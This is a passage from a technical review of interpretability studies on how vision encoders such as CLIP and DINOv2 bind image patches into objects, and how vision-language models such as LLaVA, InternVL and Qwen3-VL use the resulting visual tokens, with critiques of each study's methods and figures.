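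The higher loss shows that the rest of the network depends on what the researchers shuffled, but not that it needs binding in particular. Shuffling an equally large but unrelated part of each token would be a useful control. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks. They ran these experiments only on DINOv2-Large, so there is no equivalent evidence that CLIP uses its binding signal.

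### Binding weakens with distance

Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without ever linking the ends of a large object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by one independent researcher, measured how often a probe links two patches of the same object at different distances. With $d$ as the distance in patches, the results fit

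$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

For CLIP on COCO photographs, $\lambda$ was about 7.6 patches and $c$ about 0.42. The first term therefore falls to 37% of its starting value at 7.6 patches, about a third of the image's width on a 24 × 24 grid, and to 14% at 15 patches. For DINOv3, $\lambda$ was 5.5 patches and $c$ was 0.43. Both fits used one layer and one probe, and Singal warns that $\lambda$ changes with the probe and with how the distances are grouped. The difference between 7.6 and 5.5 therefore isn't good evidence that CLIP binds over a longer range.

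We should expect much of this decay even from an encoder that doesn't represent objects at all, because neighbouring patches have similar tokens. Suppose that the values along one of the probe's directions, $w_r$, vary smoothly across the image, with a mean of zero, a variance of one and a correlation of $e^{-d/\lambda}$ between patches at distance $d$. The average product is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w_r\cdot x)(w_r\cdot y)\right] = e^{-d/\lambda}$$

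A quadratic probe adds up such products, so its score falls with distance in the same way. Singal accepts this and bases the argument for binding on the floor, $c$, instead.

But CLIP's floor of 0.42 doesn't by itself show that distant patches of an object remain linked, because an uninformed probe trained on equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs would give every pair a probability of 0.5. Stronger evidence would be that the probe links distant patches of the same object more often than distant patches of different objects.

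On ADE20K with DINO models, accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of 2–4 patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more. The distance between patches explains most of the decline. When Singal compared DINOv3 pairs 10–15 patches apart, the probability was 0.59 on objects of 8–16 patches and 0.54 on objects of 64 or more. We can't tell from these scores whether a language model can recover a large object's extent, since such a model can combine many tokens.

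The probes were also worse at recognizing that two patches came from different objects when the objects were of the same class. Their accuracy on these pairs was lower than on pairs from objects of different classes, by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gap was still about 13 points after matching the pairs for distance or object size. A classifier based on cosine similarity had a smaller gap of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3.

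Singal correctly concludes that the probe detects a relation beyond similar features, but that relation may be membership in the same class. Two patches of the same class are more likely to belong to the same object, so training would favor a probe that compares classes even if the tokens held no information about individual objects. We would then expect a larger gap for the trained probe.

Partly hidden objects at first seemed to bind 8–10 points better than fully visible ones, but this advantage disappeared once Singal matched them for size.

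### Why two studies rank CLIP differently

Li and colleagues found a clearly weaker signal in CLIP than in DINOv2, while Singal describes CLIP's signal as comparable to DINO's. Their results seem hard to reconcile partly because they use different metrics. Singal reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random pair of patches from the same object scores higher than a random pair from different objects. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, regardless of how common each kind of pair is.

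We can roughly convert AUC to accuracy by assuming that the scores of same-object and different-object pairs follow bell curves of equal width. CLIP's AUC of 0.85 in Singal's test would then correspond to an accuracy of about 81% when 72.6% of pairs come from different objects. This is close to the 82.9% that Li and colleagues measured, so the two studies roughly agree about CLIP.

The two studies disagree about DINO. By the same conversion, DINOv2-Large's accuracy of 90.2% corresponds to an AUC of just over 0.95, well above CLIP's. But Li and colleagues used DINOv2 at its best layer on ADE20K, while Singal's comparison used DINOv3 at an early layer on COCO, where scenes are more cluttered and the probe is less accurate. The results for MAE suggest that such choices can change the score considerably. Its 76.3% accuracy at its best layer would correspond to an AUC of about 0.76, but Singal's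 single-layer test gave 0.54. A fair ranking would need to test every encoder at its best layer, on the same pairs and without cropping.

### Two individuals of the same kind

A stricter test prevents a probe from relying on class and distance. Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, used only pairs of patches that lie on objects of the same category, such as zebras. They matched each same-object pair with a different-object pair whose patches were separated by the same distance and direction. Without this matching, distance alone gave an AUC of 0.79 on COCO, so it can account for much of an unmatched score of around 0.85.

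Without training a probe, they measured the cosine similarity of the two patches' tokens and of their value vectors in each attention head, as well as the attention weights between the patches. For each measure, they chose the best layer or head on 102 images from PASCAL VOC, then tested it on 1,414 COCO images. The table gives the AUC for the base-size encoders.

| Encoder | Whole tokens | Values in one head | Attention weights in one head |
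|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.565 | 0.616 | 0.738 |
| DINOv3 | 0.602 | 0.606 | 0.765 |
| MAE | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.765 |
| CLIP | 0.611 | 0.631 | 0.746 |
| SigLIP | 0.562 | 0.584 | 0.702 |
| ImageNet-supervised | 0.594 | 0.592 | 0.625 |

CLIP does slightly better than DINOv2 here, and MAE is among the best, although it came last with the IsSameObject probe. A likely reason is that most pairs in that earlier test differed in category, which is harder to read from MAE's tokens.

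Whole tokens may still contain information about individuals despite their low scores. An attention head can pick out information that the tokens' cosine similarity barely reflects, as with the residual in CLIP's last layer. Training a quadratic probe on these matched pairs would show how much information about individuals the tokens contain.

Sabri and colleagues also found out how the attention heads separate individuals. For patch $i$, let $p_j$ be the position of patch $j$ in the grid and $A_{ij}$ the attention weight on it, rescaled so that the weights on all patches sum to one. The average place to which patch $i$ attends is then

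$$\mu_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j$$

They call $\mu_i$ the patch's attention address. Patches on one object tend to share an address even when they look different. In DINOv2, the distance between addresses distinguished two parts of one person from the same two parts taken from different people with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for token similarity. Identical copies of a zebra had different addresses, and when the researchers moved one copy, its address moved with it. The effect is weaker in CLIP, where addresses at the selected head, in layer 9 of 12, separated individuals with an AUC of 0.707 on the matched pairs.

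Part of each query specifies where in the image to attend. In 215 photographs containing several people, Sabri and colleagues selected one attention head, took a patch on one person, and replaced this part of its query with the same part from a patch on another person. In DINOv2, the head's attention moved to the second person, while an equally large random change had little effect. The swap also reversed which person the selected head attended to more in six of the other seven encoders. Later heads in DINOv2 still attended more to the first person, so the swap redirected one head without changing an identity that the whole network relies on.

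### Attaching colours to shapes

Binding can also mean attaching features to the right object. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a red circle and a blue square. To tell them apart, an encoder has to represent which colour goes with which shape.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured this in DINOv2-Large on images with 18 coloured shapes. Let $O$ be the list of which colour-shape combinations are present and $Z$ the tokens under test. The share of the uncertainty about $O$ that $Z$ resolves is

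$$\beta = 1 - \frac{H(O\mid Z)}{H(O)}$$

$H(O)$ is 39.9 bits in their test set. They estimated $H(O\mid Z)$ from the loss of trained probes. This loss can only overestimate $H(O\mid Z)$, so each percentage is in principle a lower bound.

| Tokens and probe | Share of binding information | Share beyond what the separate features explain |
|---|---|---|
| Class token, linear probe | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Class token, quadratic probe | 44.9% | 37.9% |
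| Class token, deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens, attention probe | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The result for patch tokens could be explained without any grouping of patches. The attention probe almost always gave the most weight to a patch on the object in question, and a single patch may show both the colour and the outline of a small shape.

The linear result may explain some of CLIP's failures. CLIP compares an image with text using a linear readout of the image vector. If CLIP's class token stores colour-shape combinations in the same quadratic form as DINOv2's, this readout would miss most of them even though the vector contains them. We can't confirm this without testing the linear and quadratic probes on CLIP.

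CLIP's vectors do contain this information. Huang and colleagues also tested the class token together with the average patch token, and CLIP ViT-L/14 resolved more of the binding uncertainty than DINOv2-Large on three of four datasets. On a simpler set of coloured shapes, CLIP scored 47.7% and DINOv2 scored 41.8%, while CLIP's 336-pixel version scored 56.4%. DINOv2 did better only on common attributes in natural photographs (47.0% against 39.9%).

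In the workshop paper *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for the cause of binding failures in CLIP's neurons. They computed which regions of an image with a green circle and a red square contributed to CLIP's match with "a green square", and the resulting map highlighted both objects. CLIP failed to require both features in the same object, but the map doesn't show whether the fault lies in the image encoder, the text encoder or the comparison of their outputs.

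They then made 500 images of simple shapes and recorded 24,576 neurons in CLIP ViT-L/14, counting each entry of the MLPs' outputs as a neuron. Some neurons responded to several features, such as one in layer 16 that was active for circles, squares and the colour pink. The researchers propose that this overlap, known as superposition, causes CLIP to attach features to the wrong objects.

Their test of this proposal has a flaw. For neuron $i$, let $a_f^{(i)}$ be the share of feature $f$ among the features in the images that activate the neuron most. These shares add up to one for each neuron, so the paper's measure of overlap between two features simplifies to

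$$S(f_1,f_2) = \sum_i \left(a_{f_1}^{(i)} + a_{f_2}^{(i)}\right) = \sum_i a_{f_1}^{(i)} + \sum_i a_{f_2}^{(i)}$$

If half of the neurons responded only to red and the other half only to squares, "red" and "square" would get the highest possible score without sharing any neurons. As with the linear probe, a plain sum can't show whether two things occur together, but a sum of the products $a_{f_1}^{(i)}a_{f_2}^{(i)}$ could. The outcome measures don't test binding either, because they record how well CLIP's image vectors separate single features. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues describe the correlation they found as weak.

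### One object's tokens also carry information about another

Even when an encoder distinguishes two objects, the tokens of one may contain information about the other. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, measured this on 16,288 COCO photographs. Each contained one primary object, such as a cat or a dog, and one secondary object, such as a bench, chair, couch or bed. The researchers balanced the combinations so that the presence of a couch, for example, did not help predict whether the animal was a cat or a dog. They averaged the tokens over one object and trained a linear probe to identify either that object or the other one from the average.

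Their most detailed results are for BLIP, a captioning model whose image encoder is a vision transformer with 12 layers.

| Tokens used | Naming the primary object, first → last layer | Naming the secondary object, first → last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary object's tokens | 73% → 92% | 36% → 59% |
| Secondary object's tokens | 56% → 85% | 61% → 81% |
| Class token | 51% → 91% | 39% → 66% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

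By the last layer, the animal can be identified from the couch's tokens almost as well as from its own. Boundary patches contain pixels from both objects, which could explain the 56% in the first layer but not the rise to 85%, because the boundary patches are the same at every layer. The encoder must have moved information about the animal into the couch's tokens, or made general clues in the scene easier to read.

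Khajuria and colleagues measure entanglement, the mixing of information between objects' tokens, as a ratio of two accuracies. They divide the accuracy on the primary object using the secondary object's tokens by the accuracy using the primary object's own tokens. For BLIP, this ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.92. It overstates entanglement in the first layer because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. Subtracting 50 points from both accuracies before dividing changes the rise to 0.26 to 0.83.

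Among the nine encoders tested, the more entangled ones tended to lose more accuracy on objects that the captions didn't mention (a correlation of 0.74). DINO, DINOv2 and a convolutional version of CLIP were less entangled than most.

In the base-size CLIP, probes identified a secondary object most accurately from the object's own tokens. A probe on the average of these tokens was correct in 77% of cases, and a probe on one of them chosen at random was correct in 76%. A probe on the class token was correct in 65%, which fits that token's bias towards larger objects. Comparing the image vector with text gave the correct object in only 57%.

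CLIP's ViT-L was the only model whose class token identified both objects better than the objects' own tokens did. Khajuria and colleagues suggest that this model binds objects differently. Their probe, a perceptron with default settings, may instead have had trouble with the few very large entries that Lan and colleagues found in this encoder's tokens. Rescaling the tokens and retraining the probes would help decide between these explanations, which matters because LLaVA relies on a ViT-L's patch tokens.

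## Removing an object's tokens before the language model sees them

Khajuria and colleagues trained probes that could identify an animal from the tokens of the couch next to it, but LLaVA may not use this information. To test whether it does, we can remove the tokens at the animal's location, keep the couch's, and ask LLaVA what is in the picture. Neo and colleagues ran this kind of ablation on LLaVA-1.5 in 2024. Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated it with more careful masks and a second family of models in a paper published at CVPR 2026.

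### Choosing images, tokens and controls

The experimenter replaces chosen visual tokens with the average visual token and asks the language model the same question again. The image encoder has already run by then, so the patches have exchanged information.

The images need screening because a language model can name an object based only on its surroundings. For example, LLaVA may mention a keyboard when the picture shows a desk with a monitor but no keyboard. Neo and colleagues covered each object with noise, and kept an image only if the model named the object in the original but not in the covered version. They also required the object to be small and the only one of its kind, in a photograph with fewer than four annotated objects. This left 4,318 images from COCO. Schaumlöffel and colleagues instead used an inpainting program to replace the object with plausible background. This is the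 better screen because noise is an unusual input whose effects can spread to other tokens, so the model may fail for reasons other than the missing object.

Replacing an equal number of random tokens shows how much damage any removal does. A harder control replaces the tokens with the most influence on the answer, wherever they lie. Both teams ranked tokens by integrated gradients. If $F(e)$ is the model's score for the correct answer given the visual tokens $e$, and $e^0$ is an uninformative input, token $i$ gets the score

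$$g_i = (e_i - e_i^0)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} F\!\left(e^0 + t\,(e-e^0)\right)dt$$

The integral averages the gradient along a straight line from the uninformative input to the real one. Neo and colleagues approximated it with 50 steps. This control tests whether the object's outline identifies the important tokens better than the gradient does. It doesn't compare the object with the rest of the image, because tokens with high scores may well lie on the object.

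### The 2024 test on LLaVA-1.5

Neo and colleagues asked the model to describe the image, or asked a yes/no question such as "Is there a dog in this image?" For another 100 hand-picked images, they asked questions such as "What is on the bed?" They also tested LLaVA-Phi, a variant with a different language model. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that the model no longer gave after tokens were removed.

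| Tokens replaced (average number) | LLaVA-1.5: description | LLaVA-1.5: yes/no | LLaVA-1.5: question | LLaVA-Phi: description | LLaVA-Phi: yes/no | LLaVA-Phi: question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33 | 15 | 33 | 47 | 28 | 42 |
| Object and one ring (33.4) | 72 | 51 | 87 | 83 | 86 | 96 |
| Object and two rings (60) | 77 | 64 | 92 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Outliers (3.1) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
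| Gradient-chosen (20) | 33 | 21 | 18 | 41 | 10 | 38 |
| Gradient-chosen (40) | 49 | 36 | 50 | 61 | 27 | 57 |
| Random (40) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The object's own tokens matter far more than random ones. When about 13 of them were replaced, LLaVA-1.5 lost a third of its correct descriptions, compared with 24% when 250 random tokens, or 43% of the image, were replaced. Also replacing the ring of tokens around the object raised the loss to 72%. That was more than the loss from replacing 40 tokens chosen by gradient, even though the object and its ring contain fewer than 40.

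The paper describes these results in two misleading ways. The caption of its results table says that a lower percentage means a greater impact, but the columns show decreases, so a higher percentage means a greater impact. The abstract says that accuracy falls by "over 70%" when Neo and colleagues remove object-specific tokens. For LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, this is true only if they also remove the neighbouring tokens. When they remove only the object's own tokens, accuracy falls by 15% to 47%, depending on the model and the question.

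The LLaVA-1.5 figures also seem to come from few images. Apart from the random control, all the description and yes/no results are multiples of 1/39, and the question-answering results are multiples of 1/90. If the description test used 39 images, its results of 33%, 72% and 49% correspond to 13, 28 and 19 images. The LLaVA-Phi results show the same pattern and fit larger totals, about 1,140 images for descriptions and 488 for yes/no questions. This makes them the stronger evidence, although the paper is best known for its LLaVA-1.5 results.

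### The larger replication

Schaumlöffel and colleagues started from COCO's validation images, corrected errors in the annotations, and allowed objects covering 0.4% to 60% of the image. Their final set has 2,248 objects in 1,720 images. They counted a token as an object token if its patch overlapped the object's mask by at least one pixel.

They asked the models to list the objects in the image, choosing from COCO's categories, because yes/no questions encourage guessing. When the object had been painted out, the models still answered yes to the yes/no question in 56–70% of cases, but listed the object in only 27–45%. In a separate task, the models gave the coordinates of a box around a named object. This task was scored by the success rate averaged over three thresholds for overlap with the true box (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9).

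The second model family, InternVL-3.5, uses the InternViT encoder. It receives a small version of the whole image and up to six high-resolution tiles, and merges each 2 × 2 block of tokens into one before the adapter. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy for naming the object, then for drawing its box.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 / 35.3 | 65.3 / 47.0 | 83.3 / 72.6 |
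| Object without its outer layer | 55.3 / 31.7 | 65.5 / 43.7 | 81.9 / 72.4 |
| Object | 19.4 / 5.9 | 31.4 / 7.4 | 33.2 / 11.3 |
| Object and one ring | 11.3 / 0.7 | 15.1 / 0.6 | 23.7 / 3.8 |
| Object and two rings | 10.6 / 0.3 | 12.5 / 0.3 | 20.7 / 2.0 |
| Gradient-chosen | 44.0 / 15.8 | 49.2 / 13.1 | 71.0 / 16.2 |
| Random | 56.6 / 35.1 | 63.9 / 45.3 | 83.0 / 70.5 |
| Outliers | 59.5 / 35.1 | 65.0 / 46.5 | 83.4 / 72.6 |

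For the two LLaVA models, the object tokens and the two controls, gradient-chosen tokens and random tokens, each make up 8% of the image. For InternVL, the object tokens make up 13% of the small image and 10% of the tiles, and each control makes up 16% of all tokens.

Removing the object's tokens lowers accuracy much more here than in the 2024 test. LLaVA-7B loses about two thirds of its accuracy at naming objects, even when the ring of tokens around the object is kept. Removing twice as many tokens, the 16% chosen by gradient, still leaves its accuracy at 37.3%. A repeat on PASCAL VOC gave the same ordering. LLaVA-7B's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 31.4% without the object's tokens, to 57.2% without gradient-chosen tokens, and to 73.0% without random ones.

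If the researchers kept only objects that every model identified in the original image, each model should start at 100%, but LLaVA-7B starts at 58.1%. They probably screened the objects with a different prompt, so some of the 19.4% that remains without the object's tokens may come from guesses based on context.

The InternVL results also show how ablation can underestimate what a set of tokens contains. Replacing the object's tokens only in the small image lowered naming accuracy by 9.5 points, and replacing them only in the tiles lowered it by 6.6. Replacing both lowered it by 50.1. For naming, the two views look redundant, since either alone is nearly enough, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues call them complementary rather than redundant. The small image matters more for drawing boxes, where replacing its object tokens lowered performance by 36.4 points, compared with 9.7 for the tiles.

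### Why the neighbours matter

Replacing the ring around the object may do extra damage because the encoder has moved information about the object into it. Alternatively, the mask may have missed some of the object's own patches, or the surroundings may help the model interpret what is left of the object.

The 2024 screening offers some evidence that information about an object spreads to other tokens. Neo and colleagues kept only images where covering the object's pixels with noise stopped the model from identifying the object. Replacing the object's tokens had the same effect on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions for only a third of these images. For the rest, other tokens must have held something that depended on the object's pixels, unless the noise had disrupted the model. Those tokens could include patches on the object's edge that the mask missed.

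Missing the edge can make a large difference. In the replication, replacing an object's tokens except for the outermost layer lowered LLaVA-7B's naming accuracy by just 2.8 points, while including that layer lowered it by 38.7. For the 36-token dog in the earlier example, the difference would be between replacing the inner 16 tokens and replacing all 36. The remaining 20 seem to be enough to recognise a dog. (The comparison exaggerates this somewhat, because an object only one or two tokens wide has no inner tokens, so nothing gets replaced.)

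It is unclear whether the 2024 masks included all the patches at the objects' edges. Neo and colleagues report that their objects cover 2–4% of the image, the area of 11.5 to 23 patches. If that is right, an average of 12.6 tokens is too low to include every patch that the objects touched. But they also give the size as 1,000–2,000 square pixels, which is 2–4% of the image only if the image is 224 pixels on each side. In a 336-pixel image, it would be the area of 5 to 10 patches, and 12.6 tokens could include the edges.

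The replication's masks include every patch with at least one pixel of the object, so its rings should contain none of the object's pixels, apart from remaining annotation errors. Replacing the ring, which makes up 6% of the image, still lowered naming accuracy by another 8 points in LLaVA-7B and 16 in LLaVA-13B. Replacing a random 8% of the image lowered it by about 1.5 points in each model. Imprecise masks therefore can't easily explain the whole effect.

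In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested video models with the opposite rule, counting only patches completely inside the object's box. They used questions about actions and their order from the STAR benchmark, keeping only those that the model answered correctly with the object visible and incorrectly once it was masked. The next table compares the share of accuracy lost in the three studies. For LLaVA-NeXT, the video model, it shows results on open-ended questions for the version trained on images.

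| Model and objects | Object tokens | Extra tokens in one ring | Loss without the object | Loss without object and ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, small objects | 12.6 | 165% | 33% | 72% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, objects of many sizes | about 46 | 75% | 67% | 81% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, objects in video | 354 over all frames | 34% | 82% | 90% |

The ring of neighbouring tokens matters less as the number of object tokens grows. This is expected if the missing information lies in a narrow band around the object, because the band is larger relative to a small object. The pattern doesn't show whether the band holds missed edges or information that spread from the object, and the studies also differ in their models and questions. Still, it suggests that results for 12-token objects overstate how much neighbouring tokens matter for objects of ordinary size.

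Zhang and colleagues also checked that their ablation removed the object's identity and didn't just disrupt the input. They replaced the object's visual tokens with the language model's own vector for the object's name, such as "towel". In one model, accuracy on open-ended questions recovered from 17.3% to 82.9%. Inserting a wrong name made performance worse.

Context is the least tested explanation. Screening rules out images in which the surroundings alone give the answer, but the surroundings could still help the model recognise an object from a few remaining tokens. Tokens may also support one another inside the language model. In an example from *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025), replacing a single visual token in LLaVA-NeXT lowered the score for "soup" by 3.48 in the surrounding 3 × 3 region. Replacing that region then affected the image as a whole, but a token's own contribution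 to the whole image was only 0.30.

One more condition would show whether the ring's tokens supply context or hold information that spread from the object. We could encode the inpainted photograph, which lacks the object but keeps its surroundings, and insert only its ring tokens into the original sequence, with the object's own tokens replaced by the average. If accuracy stayed at the level for removing the object alone, the ring had been supplying context. If it fell to the level for removing the ring too, the ring had held information from the object.

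Until someone runs that test, the replication gives the best estimate of the ring's importance. LLaVA gets most of the information it uses to name an object from the patches the object touches, and a smaller part from the patches next to them. Much of the increase from 33% to 72% in the 2024 test probably comes from its small objects and possibly incomplete masks.

### Questions about where objects are

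Naming an object and saying how it relates to another object may depend on different tokens. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (August 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues applied the ablation to 614 photographs from What's Up, a benchmark in which one household object is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. The model chooses among four descriptions of the relation, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. They replaced the tokens of either the target object or the reference object, using the same one-pixel rule and the same kind of average token as Schaumlöffel and colleagues.

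LLaVA-7B scored 24.8% on the intact images. Its score barely changed after any ablation, but this is uninformative because it was already near chance. LLaVA-13B started at 40.2%. Its score was 39.4% after the reference object's tokens were replaced and 36.3% when a ring of tokens around the object was replaced too, compared with 39.1% when equally many random tokens were replaced. Only Qwen2.5-VL, a newer vision-language model with a different encoder, answered well enough for a clear test.

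| Tokens replaced in Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Target's box | Reference's box | Relation | Relation with as many random tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% | – |
| Target | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Target and one ring | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| Reference | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Reference and one ring | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% | 95.1% |

Without the target's tokens, the model could rarely draw a box around it but still gave the right relation in almost 95% of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that spatial reasoning needs a coarse layout of the objects, not their precise boundaries. The results fit this view, but the researchers replaced only one object's tokens at a time. In a photograph of two objects side by side, the model could often have inferred the relation from the position of the remaining object. If the plate is in the right half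 of the picture, the mug is probably on its left.

The average tokens also leave a gap where the object was. A model that finds the plate and a gap to its left can answer correctly without any information about the mug. Replacing both objects at once would keep the model from relying on the plate, and filling the gap with background tokens from the inpainted photograph would hide where the object had been. Asking the same question about the inpainted photograph would also help, because the screening only required the model to miss the object there, and it might still get the relation right.

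The background tokens may also contain information about the layout. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this by exchanging tokens between images instead of removing them, in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*. Their simplest images show three coloured squares in a row. They replaced the tokens of a red square on the left with those of a red square that had been on the right in another image, and did the same for the square at the other end. The colours stayed where they were, so only the information about position changed.

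In Qwen2-VL, swapping only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer. When Cui and colleagues also swapped the whole strip of background around each square, the model chose the square on the wrong side. The language model was therefore using position information from background tokens, so removing an object's own tokens would leave that information in place. The researchers found similar behaviour in four other models.

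The background tokens don't necessarily encode what the object is. A linear probe trained on object tokens to classify position as "left", "middle" or "right" also worked on the background tokens above and below the object, but those tokens could just encode their own position in the image. Cui and colleagues report that the encoder represents both absolute and relative position, so both probably contribute to the probe's success.

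The position signal also affects answers about ordinary photographs. Adding the probes' directions to every visual token in COCO images corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL 2B's errors about spatial relations, compared with 13.1% for random directions. The researchers chose the strength separately for each image, which favours the method, but they report that the gains persist when they choose it using other images. However, the five models don't include LLaVA, and position is hard to read from the last layers of LLaVA's encoder. This difference may partly explain LLaVA-7B's weak spatial performance.

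### What removing the outliers shows

Outlier tokens often hold information about the whole image, so the language model could get an object's name from them, but the ablations provide little evidence that it does. In the 2024 test, replacing these tokens made LLaVA-1.5 fail on 5% of its descriptions and none of its yes/no answers. In the replication, LLaVA-7B's naming accuracy rose from 58.1% to 59.5%, and InternVL's stayed at about 83%.

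Larger drops in accuracy can be misleading without a comparison to replacing random tokens. In one of the video models that Zhang and colleagues tested, replacing an average of 13 outlier tokens lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by 15.3 points, but replacing 100 random tokens lowered it by 14.8 points, and replacing 900 lowered it by 14.7. Almost any change to the input seems to have altered about the same share of this model's answers.

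The two studies may also have removed the wrong tokens, since the adapter can change which tokens have the largest norms. Neo and colleagues measured norms after the adapter, while Schaumlöffel and colleagues don't specify the stage. Suppose the encoder produces the tokens (100, 1) and (0, 5), and an adapter multiplies the first entry by 0.01. The outputs are (1, 1) and (0, 5), so the encoder's outlier now has the smaller norm. To check whether the right tokens were removed, we would flag outliers in the encoder's output and count how many the rule applied after the adapter also flags.

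Jiang and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, avoids this problem because they removed the outliers inside the CLIP encoder. The average benchmark score still didn't change, so it is less likely that the other studies found no effect only because they removed the wrong tokens.

Still, an unchanged score shows only that the model can do these tasks without the outliers. The outliers may duplicate information in the object's own patches, much as InternVL's two views duplicate each other's information.

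When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's tokens and two rings of tokens around them, 79% of the image's tokens remained, including any outliers in the distant background. LLaVA-7B then named the object in only 10.6% of cases, and some of those answers were probably guesses. The model could therefore rarely use whatever the distant outliers contain to name the object. Replacing the outliers as well would show whether they account for any of the remaining correct answers.

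## What the language model receives and how it uses it

Removing an object's visual tokens shows whether LLaVA relies on them, but not what information they contain when they reach the language model or which layers use it. CLIP's output passes through the adapter and the language model's 32 layers before LLaVA produces an answer, and a wrong answer can come from any of these stages.

### The tokens that leave the encoder

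LLaVA-1.5 takes CLIP's patch tokens after layer 23 of 24 and discards the class token. "Visual Instruction Tuning", which introduced the original LLaVA, compared this layer with the last one and found that the model answered science questions slightly better with features from the earlier layer. The paper suggests that the last layer's features describe the image more globally, which fits the layer-by-layer measurements described earlier.

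Another reason to prefer layer 23 is that it is the last layer whose patch states affect CLIP's loss, because the class token attends to them in the final layer. Using layer 23 also avoids the final layer's attention, which degrades maps made by comparing patch tokens directly with text. A probe meant to measure what LLaVA receives should use the states after layer 23, not the encoder's final output.

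### Merged tokens, tiles and several layers

InternVL-3.5 merges 2 × 2 blocks of patches, so the 32 × 32 patches of a 448-pixel image become 256 visual tokens. This makes its object tokens less specific than LLaVA's. In the worked example from the first section, an object's 70 × 70-pixel box touches 36 patches, and about 30% of the area they cover is background. If each token covered 28 × 28 pixels, the same box would touch 12 tokens, in four columns and three rows, and 48% of their area would be background. A ring one token wide spans 1/24 of the image's width in LLaVA and 1/16 in InternVL's 448-pixel image, so the ring ablations in the previous section removed more of the surroundings in InternVL.

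When an image is split into six high-resolution tiles, InternVL's language model receives 1,792 visual tokens, 256 for each tile and 256 for a small version of the whole image. The encoder processes each tile separately, so an object that crosses a tile border appears whole only in the small version. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that InternVL needs both views to locate small objects. Removing a small object's tokens from the small version reduced InternVL's success at drawing boxes by 64.8%, and removing them from the tiles reduced it by 54.3%. For large objects, removing the tokens from the small version reduced success by 26.1%, but removing them from the tiles increased it by 6.5%.

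Some recent open models pass on several encoder layers. Qwen3-VL follows a design called DeepStack, which feeds visual information into the language model at its input and again at deeper layers. Its input receives the encoder's final features. Three intermediate encoder layers then pass through adapters of their own, and the model adds the results to the visual tokens after its first three layers:

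$$h_i^{\ell} \;\leftarrow\; h_i^{\ell} + p_\ell\!\left(z_i^{k_\ell}\right), \qquad \ell = 1, 2, 3$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the state of visual token $i$ after layer $\ell$ of the language model, $z_i^{k_\ell}$ is the encoder's output at intermediate layer $k_\ell$ for the same position, and $p_\ell$ is the adapter. The number of visual tokens stays the same.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compared an internal model trained with and without this design. With it, the average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 74.7 to 76.0. Scores rose from 71.9 to 74.2 on questions about infographics and from 89.5 to 91.1 on questions about documents, but by only 0.4 points on a benchmark of real-world photographs. In Perception Encoder, an earlier layer also helped mainly on text, charts and documents.

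### Which input the answers follow

Even if training with extra inputs improves a model, that doesn't show how the finished model uses them. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested this by feeding features from different versions of one photograph to different inputs. They recoloured a red object blue and inserted the new version's features either at the first input or at all the later ones, changing only the tokens that overlapped the object's bounding box. They then asked the model what colour the object was.

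In Qwen3-VL-8B, changing the first input changed 81 of 124 answers about the object to "blue", along with one answer about another object in the picture. Changing the later inputs changed no answers to "blue". In the original DeepStack model, however, 6 of 128 answers followed the first input and 80 followed the later ones. That model uses CLIP, and its later inputs hold a higher-resolution view of the picture instead of the outputs of other encoder layers.

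The test also gives evidence about where colour is stored, because it inserts information instead of removing it. Inserting a new colour into the object's own tokens was enough to change 65% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and 74% of the 32B version's. The other answers may have been based on the old colour still present in the later inputs or in tokens outside the box.

Qwen3-VL's later inputs do have some influence. On synthetic images of striped shapes, Du and colleagues inserted the wrong stripe direction at the later inputs of the 32B model. This changed 20% of the answers when the first input was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Without the conflicting stripes, the same blur caused no errors, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the later inputs' greater influence.

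They also removed whole inputs, replacing them with zeros or with their averages over other images, and asked about the attributes of objects in 1,000 photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each replacement.

| Input replaced | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Granite Vision | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| Later inputs, with zeros | 72.2 | 71.9 | 51.6 | 77.9 |
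| Later inputs, with averages | 72.0 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 75.7 |
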